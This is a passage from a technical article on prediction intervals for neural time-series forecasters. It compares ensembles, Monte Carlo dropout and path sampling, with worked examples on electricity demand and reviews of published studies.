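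BatchEnsemble had the most accurate forecasts and the best log-likelihood on both series. The full ensemble was a close second in accuracy and had the best-calibrated intervals on the temperature series. Dropout was less accurate than either ensemble on both series. On electricity production it also had the worst log-likelihood, although its calibration was similar to the full ensemble's. The electricity test period has only about 79 months, so even if misses are independent, measured coverage at the 90% level has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Blørstad and colleagues repeated the training five times, which reduces the effect of random starts but not the uncertainty from the short test period. The results suggest that sharing weights did no harm here, but they are weak evidence that it is better than a full ensemble.

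Another experiment measured how model uncertainty responds to unfamiliar inputs when predicting California house prices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Houses with extreme values of the two most influential features were moved from the training data to the test set, where they made up about half of the examples.

| Method | Model variance, ordinary test | Model variance, shifted test | Predicted standard deviation, shifted test | Typical error, shifted test |
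|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Full ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Single network | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Model variance rose sharply in both ensembles, as it should. But the full ensemble's predicted standard deviation, the square root of its average total variance, was more than three times its typical error, and a 90% interval based on it would be wider than the whole price scale. A few extreme houses may account for much of that average. The single network, which has no model variance, still had the best calibration scores on both versions of the test. Growing disagreement among an ensemble's networks is thus a useful warning, but its size is a poor guide to how wide the interval should be. On a second dataset, about diabetes, the same kind of shift barely changed the errors or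 the model variance.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for image classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, BatchEnsemble's log-likelihood loss was 0.230, against 0.237 for a single network, 0.210 for dropout and 0.152 for a full ensemble. Its members hardly disagreed, scoring 0.002 on a standard measure of disagreement, compared with 0.037 for the full ensemble. On heavily distorted images, the scores were 0.008 and 0.176. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and nearly always made the same prediction.

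Blørstad and colleagues suspect that image networks are the cause, because these networks already reuse the same weights across the picture, which leaves the members little room to differ. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the result on digits, which came from an ordinary network without such reuse. Zamyatin and colleagues note that Wen and co-authors, who had reported better results for images, used larger networks and trained them for longer. Until someone settles the question, a developer who uses BatchEnsemble should compute the variance of the members' means separately. If that variance stays near zero even for inputs far outside the training range, the ensemble is working as a single network.

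### FGN, a weather model built as an ensemble

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN uses a deep ensemble on a much larger scale. It consists of four networks with about 180 million weights each, trained from independent random starts (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). They forecast temperature, wind and other variables around the globe on a quarter-degree grid, in six-hour steps up to 15 days ahead.

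The four networks account for model uncertainty, and FGN uses random inputs rather than a variance head to account for data uncertainty. Each network receives 32 random numbers at every time step, which alter its calculations throughout, so running it again with new numbers gives a different possible weather map. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, which encourages maps that are consistent from place to place. A variance head would give a separate spread for each place, but would not show whether two neighbouring towns will be warm together.

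Training minimises the CRPS, estimated from two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ for each example:

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

If the two forecasts are 17 and 19 °C and the observed value is 20 °C, the mean absolute error is 2 and half the distance between the forecasts is 1, so the loss is 2 − 1 = 1. The usual CRPS formula for a set of samples also includes the zero distance between each sample and itself, which would halve the subtracted term with two samples. Training on that version would make the forecasts too similar.

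Each of the four networks produces 14 forecasts, and FGN pools all 56, giving an equal mixture of the four networks' distributions, as in the original procedure. Alet and colleagues trained FGN on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023 against GenCast, DeepMind's previous model. GenCast had outperformed the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. FGN did better than GenCast across a range of measures for both the average forecast and the whole distribution. Its calibration was generally similar or better, so pooling doesn't seem to have made the forecasts too wide. It also forecast tropical cyclone tracks significantly better.

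The comparison with GenCast doesn't isolate the benefit of having four networks, because FGN also has a different training method and each of its networks is about three times the size of GenCast. FGN does show that a full ensemble can be practical for very large models. Training each network took about 490 processor-days on Google's specialised chips. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one chip, eight times faster than GenCast, and all 56 forecasts can run at the same time.

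## Building intervals with Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout estimates model uncertainty by switching off random units of a trained network and measuring how much the forecast changes. It requires only one trained network, so training takes far less compute than for an ensemble of ten.

### The procedure

Dropout began as a way to limit overfitting. For each training example, the program switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability $p$, the dropout rate. It multiplies the remaining outputs by $1/(1-p)$ to keep their expected total the same. After training, developers ordinarily turn dropout off and get one forecast per input. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

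1. Train the network with dropout.
2. For each new input, run the network $T$ times, usually 30 to 100, with a new random set of units switched off each time. This gives forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_T$.
3. Estimate the noise variance $\sigma^2$, either with a variance head or from the squared errors on held-out data.
4. As in a deep ensemble, average the forecasts to get $\mu_*$ and add their variance to the noise variance:

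$$ \sigma_*^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t-\mu_*)^2$$

If the total error is roughly normal, the 90% interval is $\mu_* \pm 1.645\,\sigma_*$.

Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread but doesn't reduce the spread itself. A standard deviation estimated from 30 passes is typically off by about 13%, and one from 100 passes by about 7%. When noise makes up most of the variance, 30 passes are enough.

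### The missing noise term

The most common error is to skip step 3 and use only the spread of the passes. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 megawatts for the passes and 5 megawatts for the noise. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{2^2+5^2} = 5.39$ megawatts, so the 90% interval should be ± 8.9 megawatts. An interval based on the passes alone would be ± 3.3 megawatts and would cover about 46% of outcomes. Even if the noise were only as large as the spread of the passes, coverage would fall to 76%.

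The mistake is easy to make because each of the $T$ forecasts estimates the average outcome, but together they look like a sample of possible outcomes.

A missing noise term probably explains some very low coverage figures for dropout. In *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, Pang and Margellos (2025) used dropout as a baseline for OSCP, their method for setting interval widths from errors on held-out series. On daily Covid-19 cases in regions of the UK, dropout intervals with target coverage of 85%, 90% and 95% achieved 12.8%, 15.6% and 19.3%.

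These percentages measure joint coverage, which counts a forecast as covered only if all 50 of its days fall inside their intervals. Daily intervals with correct 90% coverage would contain all 50 days in 0.5% of forecasts if misses were independent from day to day ($0.9^{50}$), and in 90% if errors were perfectly correlated across days. Joint coverage of 15.6% therefore doesn't by itself show that the daily intervals were too narrow.

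The widths are more informative. Giving each day a 99.8% interval guarantees at least 90% joint coverage, because the chance of missing any of the 50 days is at most 50 × 0.2% = 10%. For normal errors, a 99.8% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 90% one. But OSCP's intervals, which reached 91.4% joint coverage, were 15.6 times as wide as the dropout intervals. The joint requirement accounts for a factor of about two, and the dropout intervals seem to have been too narrow by a further factor of about eight. This estimate is rough because errors in Covid forecasts are unlikely to be normal and OSCP gives every region the same widths.

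Pang and Margellos describe no noise term for dropout, and their simulated data suggest that they did not use one. The table shows joint coverage at a 90% target. Size is the total length, area or volume of the prediction regions, depending on the number of variables.

| Dataset | Steps | Dropout coverage | Dropout size | OSCP coverage | OSCP size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving particles, noise 0.01 | 25 | 91.4% | 2.34 | 90.5% | 0.69 |
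| Moving particles, noise 0.05 | 25 | 42.7% | 2.36 | 90.6% | 4.43 |
| Drone flights | 10 | 82.6% | 6.76 | 90.2% | 8.59 |
| Covid-19 cases | 50 | 15.6% | 8.55 | 91.4% | 133.4 |

When the noise in the particle simulation rose fivefold, OSCP's regions grew to more than six times their size, while the dropout regions grew by less than 1%. A noise term estimated from the data would have widened the dropout regions. Their good coverage at low noise was partly luck, since they were 3.4 times as large as OSCP's. These results show the risk of using only the spread of the dropout predictions, but they are weak evidence about dropout with a noise term.

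### The argument that dropout is Bayesian

The noise term was part of the method from the start. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derived the procedure from Bayesian inference, which treats the weights $\omega$ as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over weights, updates it with the training data $D$ to get a posterior distribution, and averages the forecasts over the posterior:

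$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

For a large network, no one can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ that takes fixed weight matrices and sets random columns to zero, which is the same as switching off random units. The best $q$ minimises

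$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int q(\omega)\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from the prior $p(\omega)$.

The sum measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the training data. Estimating each integral with one random draw gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The KL term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits $q$, and each pass with dropout switched on uses weights drawn from $q$.

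The model also assumes that outcomes scatter normally around each network's forecast with variance $1/\tau$. The predictive variance is therefore $1/\tau$ plus the variance of the passes. In the theory, $\tau$ follows from the settings used in training:

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{2N\lambda}{(1-p)\,\ell^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $\ell$ is a length scale that expresses how smooth the developer expects the function to be. Doubling $\ell$ halves the noise standard deviation, even if the network and its errors stay the same. In their benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani instead chose $\tau$ to maximise the likelihood of validation data. A forecaster should likewise take the noise from observed errors or a variance head.

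On the Boston housing data, the log-likelihood loss was 2.46 with dropout and 2.59 with the dropout rate set to zero, so the noise term accounted for most of the performance on this measure. The typical error also fell slightly with dropout, from 3.07 to 2.97.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested dropout networks outside their training range, using about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle correctly. With ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, the spread of predictions across dropout passes increased with distance from the training data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded. LSTMs also use units that level off, so the dropout spread of an LSTM demand forecaster might stop growing in an extreme heatwave.

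### How the dropout rate sets the width

Suppose that a forecast is the sum of contributions $c_j$ from the units in the last hidden layer, and dropout applies only to that layer. The variance of the passes is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_t) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

The developer largely determines how much dropout adds to the interval's width by choosing the dropout rate. If 100 units each contribute 10 megawatts to a forecast of 1,000 megawatts, the standard deviation of the forecast across passes is 23 megawatts at a dropout rate of 5%, 33 at 10% and 50 at 20%.

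Training partly counteracts that choice. For a network trained on squared error, the expected loss over all random masks (the sets of units switched off) is

$$\Big(y-\sum_j c_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

so training itself penalises the spread, and does so more strongly at higher rates. This may be why Gal and Ghahramani found almost the same spread at rates of 10% and 20% once their tanh networks had converged, although the spreads had differed early in training.

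Neither term depends on the number of training examples, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that duplicating the whole dataset any number of times doesn't change the distribution of the passes if the dropout rate and penalties stay fixed. In Bayesian inference, by contrast, a thousand observations of the same kind leave much less doubt about the weights than one.

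Osband and colleagues call their result somewhat contrived, but more data can also fail to reduce the spread of dropout predictions in a simple example. Suppose the network has to learn a single average, 1,000 megawatts, from $N$ evenings on which demand has a standard deviation of 300 megawatts. With 100 equal units and a 10% dropout rate, the spread is about 33 megawatts for any $N$. The actual standard error of the average is $300/\sqrt{N}$, which is 30 megawatts for 100 evenings and 3 for 10,000.

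Overestimating model uncertainty on familiar inputs has little effect on a prediction interval. Combining a spread of 33 megawatts with noise of 300 gives a total of 302, so the interval is less than 1% too wide. The error matters more in reinforcement learning, which Osband and colleagues were concerned with, because a program there chooses actions partly according to its model uncertainty. For forecasters, underestimating model uncertainty when data are scarce is a bigger problem. With only three comparable evenings, the real standard error is 173 megawatts and the total should be 346. A dropout interval based on 302 would cover about 85% of outcomes instead of 90%, even if the noise term were exactly right.

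### Tuning or learning the rate

One reply is to tune the dropout rate by training a network at each of several rates and keeping the one with the highest likelihood on validation data. If more data justify a smaller spread, tuning should select a lower rate. But trying four rates means training four networks, which could have formed a small ensemble. Trying every combination of those rates across three layers would require 64 networks.

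Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, proposed learning the rates during training instead. They had already acknowledged that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which eventually harms the fit. Their loss adds a term for each layer:

$$-\frac{K}{N}\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

where $K$ is the number of units that dropout can switch off. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate up towards one half. The push weakens as $N$ grows, and the need to fit the data then pulls the rate down.

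Training adjusts settings by small steps, and a unit that is either on or off doesn't respond smoothly to a small change in $p$. Concrete dropout therefore replaces the on-off switch with

$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The unit's output is multiplied by $1-\tilde{z}$. Most values of $\tilde{z}$ are close to 0 or 1, but each varies smoothly with $p$.

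To test the method, Gal and colleagues fitted networks with three layers of 1,024 units to data from a straight line plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the spread of predictions across passes fell and the estimated noise approached 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 50% to between 20% and 40%, which is still high for such a simple function and so much data. Osband and colleagues agree that learning the rate improves the approximation, but object that nothing guarantees how fast the spread converges or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

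On several regression benchmarks, the learned dropout rate for the input layer always fell to almost zero, which suggests that dropping raw inputs such as temperature is seldom useful.

### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

Other critics reject the Bayesian interpretation itself. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating its posterior. On test problems with an exact solution, they found that the dropout distribution gave zero probability to the true model. This can happen because a network with $K$ units subject to dropout has at most $2^K$ masks, and any function that none of these masks produces gets zero probability. Gal and Ghahramani had noted that their distribution has many separate peaks, which Le Folgoc and colleagues call an artefact of the design, absent from the true posterior.

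*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) also criticizes the method, comparing it with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. These two benchmarks converge to the same posterior when layers are very wide, which gives a firm standard for comparison. The introduction also cites earlier evidence that Monte Carlo dropout is highly sensitive to the dropout rate and agrees poorly with true posteriors.

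A demand forecaster can use dropout without settling this dispute, because coverage and the interval score are calculated the same way however an interval was produced. But the criticisms remove a reason to trust the intervals before testing them, since the Bayesian derivation doesn't guarantee that the spread is the right size, particularly for inputs unlike any in the validation period.

### Dropout in recurrent networks

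A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its state, from each step of the input window to the next. Before 2015, developers usually drew a new dropout mask at every step and applied it only to the inputs and outputs, because random changes to the connections between steps accumulated over long sequences and obscured the signal. With a 10% dropout rate and a new mask at each step, a given unit has a $0.9^{168}$ chance, or about one in 50 million, of staying on through all 168 hours of a demand window.

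Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by drawing one mask per sequence and using it at every step. For a simple recurrent network, the state $h_t$ is

$$h_t = \tanh\big((x_t\circ z_x)W + (h_{t-1}\circ z_h)U + b\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $W$, $U$ and $b$ are weights, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The masks $z_x$ and $z_h$ have no time index because they stay the same throughout the sequence. At a 10% rate, about 90% of the units can then carry information across the whole window.

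The Bayesian interpretation of dropout also requires using one mask for the whole sequence. Each mask corresponds to one draw of the weights, and a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. Drawing a new mask at each step would mean using a different network each time. For the same reason, the mask must stay fixed while a forecaster generates a path over several future steps.

Gal and Ghahramani tested their method on language modelling and sentiment analysis, where it reduced overfitting and outperformed earlier forms of dropout. Those tests support using it to train recurrent networks, but they don't measure the coverage of forecast intervals.

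### Uber's forecasting system

Uber was an early user of dropout intervals for time series. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, forecast the number of trips completed the next day in eight large North American cities from the previous 28 days. They trained on three years of data, validated on the next four months and tested on the following eight.

An LSTM encoder condenses the 28 days into a short list of features. A second network combines these with external information, such as holidays, to make the forecast. Zhu and Laptev used a dropout rate of 5% in every layer, with one mask per sequence in the encoder. They estimated the noise variance as the mean squared error on the validation data, so that it wouldn't depend on an assumed length scale. The table shows the coverage of their nominal 95% intervals as they added each source of variance.

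| Sources of variance | Average coverage | Chicago (lowest) | Boston (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in the encoder as well | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
| Both, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

The noise term brought average coverage to the target, but the intervals were too narrow for Chicago and too wide for Boston. The percentages imply 263 test days per city, so the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points if misses were independent. Coverage in both cities is more than three standard errors from 95%. A single noise variance for all eight cities would produce this pattern if trips were harder to predict in Chicago than in Boston.

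Zhu and Laptev attribute the improvement from the encoder to its response to unusual inputs. But dropout in more layers also widens the intervals on ordinary days, so higher coverage alone doesn't establish that explanation. Better evidence is that New Year's Eve had the widest intervals of six holidays, and Uber already knew it was the hardest day to predict.

Adding the spread to the validation error counts some model uncertainty twice, as does mixing ensemble members whose variances come from held-out data. Zhu and Laptev accept that this double counting makes the intervals conservative. Average coverage was still only 95.2%, so errors were probably larger in the test period than in the validation months.

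Uber also used the intervals to detect faults in its services, raising an alarm when a measurement fell outside its 95% interval. On 100 metrics that people had checked by hand, the system found all 17 real anomalies and raised four false alarms. It ran a few hundred passes for each metric within ten milliseconds, so the repeated passes were not too slow at this scale.

### An early simulation study

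*Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks* (Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo, 2021) used simulations to compare dropout with a bootstrap ensemble and a new randomised ensemble. Each network in the randomised ensemble permanently loses a random set of units before training, so the networks differ in structure as well as starting weights. The simulations used 1,200 independent examples for training and 300 for testing, with no time order.

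One task was a linear function with some interactions between inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1. The table gives results for 70 passes or 70 networks.

| Dropout rate | Dropout: coverage of 90% intervals | Dropout: mean squared error | Randomised ensemble: coverage | Randomised ensemble: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 3.03 | 90% | 1.71 |
| 1% | 92% | 2.91 | 90% | 1.73 |
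| 5% | 99% | 3.83 | 91% | 1.94 |
| 10% | 98% | 3.89 | 91% | 2.22 |
| 20% | 100% | 6.64 | 90% | 2.46 |

The bootstrap ensemble's intervals had 92% coverage, and its mean squared error was 1.73. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues conclude that dropout intervals are correct only at suitable dropout rates, and that the rate with the lowest error on new data, here 1%, is a good choice.

The intervals were too wide at higher dropout rates because of a stronger form of the double counting in Uber's system. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues estimated the noise variance from the errors on the test data itself. At a 20% rate, that variance was 6.64, which alone would give about 90% coverage if the errors were normally distributed. Adding the spread of the dropout passes raised coverage to nearly 100%.

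The same choice makes the randomised ensemble's coverage look better than it should. Its formula divides the spread between networks by the number of networks, so the interval depends almost entirely on the measured test errors and is almost guaranteed to cover about 90%. A forecaster can't measure those errors in advance, so the study is better evidence about accuracy than about coverage.

On a nonlinear task with a 0.5% dropout rate, all three methods had coverage of 91% or 92%. But dropout had a mean squared error of 20.2, compared with 3.5 for the randomised ensemble and 4.4 for the bootstrap, so its intervals must have been more than twice as wide. The networks in both tasks had only five hidden units, so switching one off removes a fifth of the network. A demand forecaster with hundreds of units would lose much less accuracy at the same dropout rate.

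## Extending intervals over several steps

Errors in a 24-hour day-ahead forecast tend to persist from one hour to the next. This dependence affects how wide the later intervals should be, and it matters even more for whole-day quantities such as total energy use.

### Direct and recursive forecasts

A direct forecaster has one output layer that covers every horizon, like the quantile head with 72 outputs or the multi-horizon forecaster of Wen and colleagues. It learns the size of the errors at each horizon from examples at that horizon. It can't forecast beyond the longest horizon it was trained on.

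A recursive forecaster predicts one step, adds the prediction to its input window and runs again:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = g(y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+2} = g(\hat{y}_{t+1}, y_t, \dots)$$

The same network can then reach any horizon, but from the second step on, its inputs contain its own errors.

Feeding back only the predicted mean makes later intervals too narrow. Suppose demand deviates from its usual daily pattern, and each hour's deviation is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. The variance $h$ steps ahead is

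$$25\,\big(1 + 0.64 + 0.64^2 + \dots + 0.64^{h-1}\big)$$

which gives a standard deviation of 5 megawatts for the first hour, 6.4 for the second and 8.3 for the 24th. A network that receives its own means as if they were observations would predict 5 every time. Its nominal 90% interval would cover only 68% of outcomes at the 24th hour.

### Path sampling in DeepAR

Feeding back random draws instead of means solves this problem. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, describe an LSTM forecaster from Amazon that works this way:

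1. Run the network over the input window, which is 168 hours for electricity consumption, to get its state at the forecast origin.
2. Predict a distribution for the next value. DeepAR uses a normal distribution for continuous data and a negative binomial distribution for sales counts.
3. Draw one value at random from that distribution.
4. Feed the value back as the next input, and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last horizon. The values form one path.
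5. Return to the state at the forecast origin and draw another path, until there are 200.

At each step, the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 200 values. In the demand example, a first draw 5 megawatts above the mean raises the next mean by 4, so the paths spread out to the correct 8.3 without a separate calculation. The network learns the noise at each step from data, so the intervals don't have to widen at every step.

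Using a limited number of paths adds sampling error. For normally distributed values, the standard error of each bound is about 15% of their standard deviation with 200 paths and 5% with 2,000, the number Blørstad and colleagues drew.

DeepAR is trained on the true previous values, but when forecasting it receives its own sampled values. This mismatch can cause serious problems in language tasks. Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in forecasting, and mixing sampled values into training didn't significantly improve accuracy. Blørstad and colleagues instead trained their recurrent networks on the networks' own predictions throughout. Neither study isolates the effect of this choice on coverage.

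### Keeping one model for each path

DeepAR's paths come from one network, so their spread represents only data uncertainty. A deep ensemble adds model uncertainty if its members draw separate paths, and one member should generate every step of a given path. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, distinguish this rule from picking a random member at each step. They assume that the true relation doesn't change over time, so a model that is wrong in one hour is likely to be wrong in the same way in the next.

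Suppose an ensemble forecasts hourly changes in the level of a reservoir. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, and the predicted changes have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres across members. A member that is 2 millimetres too high every hour is 48 millimetres too high after 24 hours. If each simulated path uses the same member throughout, the variance after 24 hours is 24 × 25 + 48² = 2,904, a standard deviation of 54 millimetres. If paths switch members every hour, the members' errors largely cancel, and the variance is 24 × (25 + 4) = 696, a standard deviation of 26 millimetres. If the correct standard deviation is 54 millimetres, nominal 90% intervals based on 26 millimetres cover about 58% of outcomes.

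Keeping the same member throughout each path also makes it possible to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty at any horizon. The average variance among paths from the same member measures data uncertainty (600 here), and the variance of the members' average paths measures model uncertainty (2,304 here).

*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) compared ways of carrying an ensemble's uncertainty forward. It used five simulated systems, such as predator and prey populations, with three noise levels each. Its calibration error is the sum of the squared coverage errors at nine nominal levels from 10% to 90%. The third column of the table converts this sum into a typical coverage error per level.

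| What the ensemble feeds back | Calibration error | Typical coverage error | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own sampled values | 0.075 | 9 points | 11.48 |
| Predicted means only | 0.21 | 15 points | 7.56 |
| Draws from one normal distribution, merged across members at every step | 0.68 | 27 points | 3.63 |

Merging the members at every step discards which member produced each path, so differences between members can't build up. However, feeding back means gave better calibration than sampling paths in four of the 15 cases, mostly those with little noise. One system has much larger values than the rest and dominates the mean widths. Shahid and Fleming's own method had the lowest average calibration error, 0.046. It makes a recursive point forecast and takes the interval from the forecaster's errors in similar situations.

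In Chua and colleagues' robot-control tasks, the choice of propagation method made little difference to performance. But a controller mainly has to identify the best action, which it can often do even if its intervals are too wide or too narrow.

With Monte Carlo dropout, a mask should stay fixed along a path if it represents one possible model, as it does in Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation. The noise still needs a new draw at every step. If the masks' predictions for the reservoir also have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres an hour, a fixed mask contributes a standard deviation of 48 millimetres after 24 hours, while a new mask every hour contributes about 10 millimetres.

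*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) found better results with a new mask at every step, but it used dropout to vary a simulated environment while training a controller. Changing the mask more often exposed the controller to over a thousand times as many variants of that environment, which can make the controller more robust but doesn't give the right spread for a forecast.

A quantile head gives a separate interval for each step but doesn't produce paths across steps. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PathFM* that many leading pretrained forecasters have this limitation, including Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0. Training several quantile networks doesn't remove it, because each network leaves the dependence between steps unspecified.

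### Coverage of the whole path

As in the Covid-19 forecasts, intervals with 90% coverage at each step will usually miss part of the path. All 24 hourly intervals contain the actual demand about 8% of the time if misses are independent and 90% of the time if the errors are perfectly correlated. For real demand, the rate lies somewhere in between.

Per-step coverage is enough for an operator who sets reserves separately for each hour, but whole-path coverage matters when a single miss can disrupt the plan. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dam manager who schedules a week of water releases.

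The 99.8% daily intervals in the Covid-19 example use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed miss rate equally among the steps and works whatever the dependence between them. For 90% joint coverage over 24 hours, each hour's interval may miss 0.42% of the time, so every hour needs a 99.6% interval, which for normal errors is 1.74 times as wide as a 90% one. If the errors move together, much of that width is unnecessary. A quantile head would also have to predict roughly the 0.2% and 99.8% quantiles, which are hard to learn.

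Sampled paths allow a narrower band that uses the dependence. Let $m_h$ and $s_h$ be the mean and standard deviation of the paths at step $h$. For each path $j$, Perez-Diaz and colleagues compute its largest deviation relative to the spread:

$$d^{(j)} = \max_h \frac{\big|y^{(j)}_{t+h} - m_h\big|}{s_h}$$

The band is $m_h \pm c\,s_h$, where $c$ is the 90th percentile of each path's largest absolute standardized deviation over the horizon. For normal errors over 24 hours, $c$ is about 2.85 if the errors are independent across hours and 1.645 if they are perfectly correlated. The band contains 90% of the model's own paths, but its coverage of real outcomes depends on how realistic those paths are, so that coverage needs checking on held-out data.

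### Why hourly quantiles don't add up to a daily one

The expected daily total is the sum of the hourly means, but the 95th percentile of the total is generally not the sum of the hourly 95th percentiles. The variance of a total includes the covariance of every pair of hours:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{24} Y_h\Big) = \sum_{h=1}^{24} \mathrm{Var}(Y_h) + 2\sum_{h<k}\mathrm{Cov}(Y_h, Y_k)$$

Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 in every hour. Each hourly 90% interval is then ± 8.2 regardless of how the errors in different hours are related, but the width of the interval for the daily total depends heavily on that relationship.

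| Hourly errors | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.5 | ± 40 |
| Correlation of 0.8 after one hour, 0.64 after two, and so on | 66.4 | ± 109 |
| Moving together perfectly | 120 | ± 197 |

Adding the hourly bounds gives ± 197 for the daily total, which is right only in the last case. Assuming the hourly errors are independent gives ± 40, which covers about 46% of daily totals in the middle case.

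Assuming independence has the opposite effect on the daily peak. If every hour has the same mean, the 95th percentile of the peak is 14.3 above that mean when the errors are independent but only 8.2 above it when they move together, because with independent errors each of the 24 hours is a separate chance for unusually high demand.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that the distributions at each step can't determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole path, because infinitely many path distributions share the same distributions at each step. Forecasters who have only quantiles must therefore add an assumption about the dependence between steps, usually through a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions into one for the whole path.

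One way to fit a copula is to find the quantile level at which each past outcome fell in its forecast, then estimate how these levels are correlated across hours. The forecaster then draws new sets of correlated levels and converts each level into the predicted quantile for its hour, so each set produces one path. This method requires predictions at many quantile levels, and its results depend on the choice of copula.

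To get an interval for a total over several steps with DeepAR, the forecaster sums each sampled path, then takes percentiles of the sums. Salinas and colleagues tested how much the dependence between weeks matters, using weekly sales of about 40,000 Amazon products. They shuffled the sampled values among paths within each week, which left every weekly distribution unchanged but removed that dependence. For nine-week totals, calibration became worse and the pinball loss at the 90th percentile rose by 10%.

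Yao and colleagues' PathFM, a pretrained model from Amazon and Caltech, starts from random numbers for all future steps and transforms them together into a path, so it doesn't have to feed each predicted value back in to get the next. Its 126-million-parameter version produces 32 paths in about 52 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

Yao and colleagues compared PathFM with quantile models on 94 tasks, using scores for quantities such as totals, maxima and the time at which a series first crosses a threshold. They turned the quantile forecasts into paths by assuming either independence or perfect dependence between steps, and kept whichever scored better overall. On these path scores, the larger PathFM model had a skill of 0.546, compared with 0.487 for TimesFM-3. On a benchmark of per-step scores, TimesFM-3 scored higher, with 0.490 against 0.474.

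A model that forecasts single hours well can therefore be worse than others at forecasting whole days. However, this comparison tested the quantile models with only the two extreme forms of dependence between steps, and a fitted copula might narrow the gap. Sampling paths directly doesn't guarantee good path forecasts either. Sundial, another pretrained model that does this, had the lowest path skill of the nine models compared (0.401) and the worst per-step scores.

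### Ranking whole forecasts by uncertainty

*SGA* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled paths for a different purpose, to give each multi-step forecast a single uncertainty score. It tests 11 pretrained forecasters on 27 datasets, including energy, retail and transport data. Five of the forecasters sample one value at a time, four predict quantiles and two generate whole paths.

The slicing-graphing-alignment (SGA) method draws 20 paths for each forecast and cuts them into slices of four steps. It merges slices that cover the same steps and have similar shapes, then links consecutive slices in a graph. The uncertainty score is the sum of the slices' uncertainties, with extra weight for slices that many branches lead into. The score is low when the paths stay close together and merge into a few slices, and high when they diverge.

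The evaluation measures ranking. Sort $n$ forecasts from the least to the most uncertain, and let $R_k$ be the average error of the first $k$. The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of these values,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n}{n}$$

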